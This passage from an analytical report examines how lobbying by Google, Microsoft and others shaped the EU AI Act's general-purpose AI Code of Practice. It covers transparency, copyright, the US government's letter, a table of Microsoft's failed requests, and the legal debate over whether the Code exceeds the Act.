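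The final text partly reversed the change. Signatories must consider possible harms to fundamental rights when they list a model's risks, but the text did not restore discrimination to the risks they must always assess. The evidence that the lawmakers' protest caused this revision is about as strong as the evidence that the companies' papers caused the earlier one, since in both cases a specific demand came shortly before a matching revision.

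### Public reporting

In February, Google objected to the second draft's public transparency requirements, saying they would create security risks and went beyond the Act. Both Google and Microsoft disliked having to produce reports every six months, and Microsoft wanted companies to update them only when a model's risks changed significantly.

The final Code still requires an update every six months for a signatory's most capable models, with exceptions, but it requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex on 9 July, the day before the Code was published, that members of Parliament from several parties were protesting against weaker rules on assessing risk and the "last-minute removal" of public transparency. "Removal" is slightly overstated, since companies must still publish summaries where necessary.

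Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion piece, alleges that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. If the change really came at the last minute, that access would have given them an opportunity to influence it that campaigners lacked. It wouldn't show what the companies did with that opportunity, and the Commission could point out that Article 55 contains no duty to publish safety results.

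Not all developers wanted less openness. Hugging Face develops models itself, but its business depends on people being able to examine and reuse other developers' work. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, the company regretted that firms building on a model would no longer learn what the model's training data consisted of. The final documentation form does give those firms the categories of data source.

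### Copyright

Copyright provoked more resistance than external evaluation or risk mitigation, according to a non-profit source who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory. Under the second draft, companies were to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others. The third draft changed this to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". It also replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

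Google and Microsoft had argued that the earlier wording reversed the burden of proof by making companies demonstrate their compliance before anyone had accused them of wrongdoing. The revisions addressed that specific complaint. Authors' groups replied that the burden now fell on writers, who usually cannot find out whether a company trained on their books.

### The American government's letter

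In late April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission about the third draft of the Code. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reports that the Mission also sent the letter to several European governments and said the EU shouldn't adopt the Code in its current form. Haeck, who obtained a copy for Politico, quotes the Mission's complaint that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act", a complaint American companies had already been making for months.

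In 2023 the White House wanted the pledges to lead to an international code of conduct. Less than two years later, under another president, the US government opposed a European code that built on some of those pledges.

The letter's effect is unclear. The Commission missed its 2 May deadline a few days later, but the timetable was already tight, and CCIA blamed the delay on months of debate over proposals outside the Act's scope. The Commission still published the Code before the duties began to apply. *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025) quotes an AI Office official as saying that American companies hadn't changed their attitude to the Code since the change of administration. Nobody has identified a provision that the letter changed in a way the companies hadn't already asked for.

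### Requests that failed

Lists of concessions make lobbying look more successful than it was, because they leave out the requests that went nowhere. Microsoft's April paper allows a fairer count, as it sets out specific amendments that can be checked against the final text. Here are six of them:

| Microsoft's request, April 2025 | Granted? | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Make external assessment optional | No | Compulsory, with two exceptions |
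| Take harmful manipulation off the compulsory list | No | Always assessed |
| Stop asking about computation used to run a model | No | The form asks for the amount used in a sample task |
| Accept ranges for the amount of training data | No | The AI Office gets a figure, not a range |
| Drop the duty to report near misses | Largely | Relevant only if a serious incident follows |
| Drop a separate risk assessment due four weeks after notification | Yes | Only the Framework is due then |

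Microsoft had good arguments for the two requests that succeeded. The Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out events that merely might have caused harm. Four weeks after notification, many companies would still be training the model, so an assessment then would have been largely guesswork. Microsoft's argument about manipulation was weaker. It said the risk depends on the finished product and is hard to measure in the model alone, but testers can at least try to measure a model's skill at persuasion before anyone builds a product on it.

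The count is crude, since the requests differ in importance and Microsoft may have asked for more than it expected to get. But it suggests that requests did better when the Act's text or a practical difficulty supported them.

European industry groups, like American companies, asked for a lighter Code. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve associations from Europe's digital sector called the third draft encouraging but still insufficient. In *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), the German industry association Bitkom said the final text was simpler and closer to the Act than the first drafts, but still complained of bureaucracy. Google signed the Code but warned about trade secrets, copyright and slower approvals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025).

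Benifei and Michael McNamara, who chair Parliament's working group on the Act, welcomed the final text. In CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, they acknowledge that lobbying and geopolitics shaped the drafting but say the result strikes a balance between industry and civil society. The safety chapter's chairs mention only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

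### Whether the Code exceeds the Act

The companies' main legal complaint had an independent supporter. The legal scholar Martin Ebers, in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), argued that the third draft created duties the legislators never agreed to, and gave external evaluators as his first example. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Act lets the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a decision that carries out a law.
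2. An implementing act may not amend or supplement the law itself.
3. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and recital 114 lets a provider do it internally.
4. If the Commission approves a code that demands outside assessment, it is therefore adding to the Act without the legislators' consent.

The usual reply to concerns about developers' influence is that signing the Code is voluntary. The law firm briefing *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, from Paul, Weiss, quotes the official position that the Code only helps providers meet existing duties and creates no new ones. Ebers, who anticipated this argument, expects the Code to shape how the Commission enforces the Act against all providers, including those that don't sign. He also thinks the Court of Justice would treat the Code as part of EU law, as it already treats harmonised standards.

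Companies that stay outside the Code do face practical pressure, as he says, but they can still defend their own methods, and the Commission can fine them only for breaching the Act. Article 55 also requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, so a code has to define that standard, which for some risks arguably includes outside testing. His objection is stronger against the five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks, because the Act has a definition there and the Code seems to go beyond it.

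Ebers was less accurate about the process. He wrote that it lacked input from Parliament and oversight by the member states, but the third draft records meetings with representatives of both. Parliament's negotiators meanwhile complained that the same draft did too little. Both criticisms of the draft may be correct, because a text can exceed the Act on evaluators and fall short of it on fundamental rights.

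### Who decides what systemic risk means

The Act left a lot undecided, which made lobbying over the Code important. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that legislators used "systemic risk" as a placeholder because they did not know what these models might do. The term's established meaning in finance is a chain of failures within one system, such as banks that collapse because they owe each other money. The Act stretches it to cover harm to health, safety, rights and society as a whole. Carey thinks this gives the appearance of action while private companies decide what the risks are.

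The Code takes part of that decision away from companies by naming four risks that every signatory must assess and specifying how good their tests must be. Companies still decide where to draw their tiers and how much risk to accept, which is a lot to leave to businesses that lose money when a release is late. Carey's criticism holds on this point, and it would apply even if no company had lobbied.

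It is doubtful that officials could have written the limits themselves. Developers had the models, the test results and most of the people who knew how to run the tests. In July 2025 the safety chapter's chairs wrote that the AI Office had exceptional staff but too few of them, all working to urgent deadlines, and that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job". They recommended a foresight unit to do it. Carey grants that regulators were in a difficult position, because they had to act before anyone agreed on how the risks would appear, and he does not argue for leaving the models unregulated.

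The drafters had to learn from companies, but that doesn't justify giving companies better access than their critics. The Commission could have published the minutes of the provider workshops, or held a workshop for civil society before the third draft, without losing any technical advice.

The same questions will come up whenever the Code changes. Its chairs suggested reviewing the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. Meta, which never signed the Code, is already lobbying for a revision, according to its German register entry from June 2026, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026).
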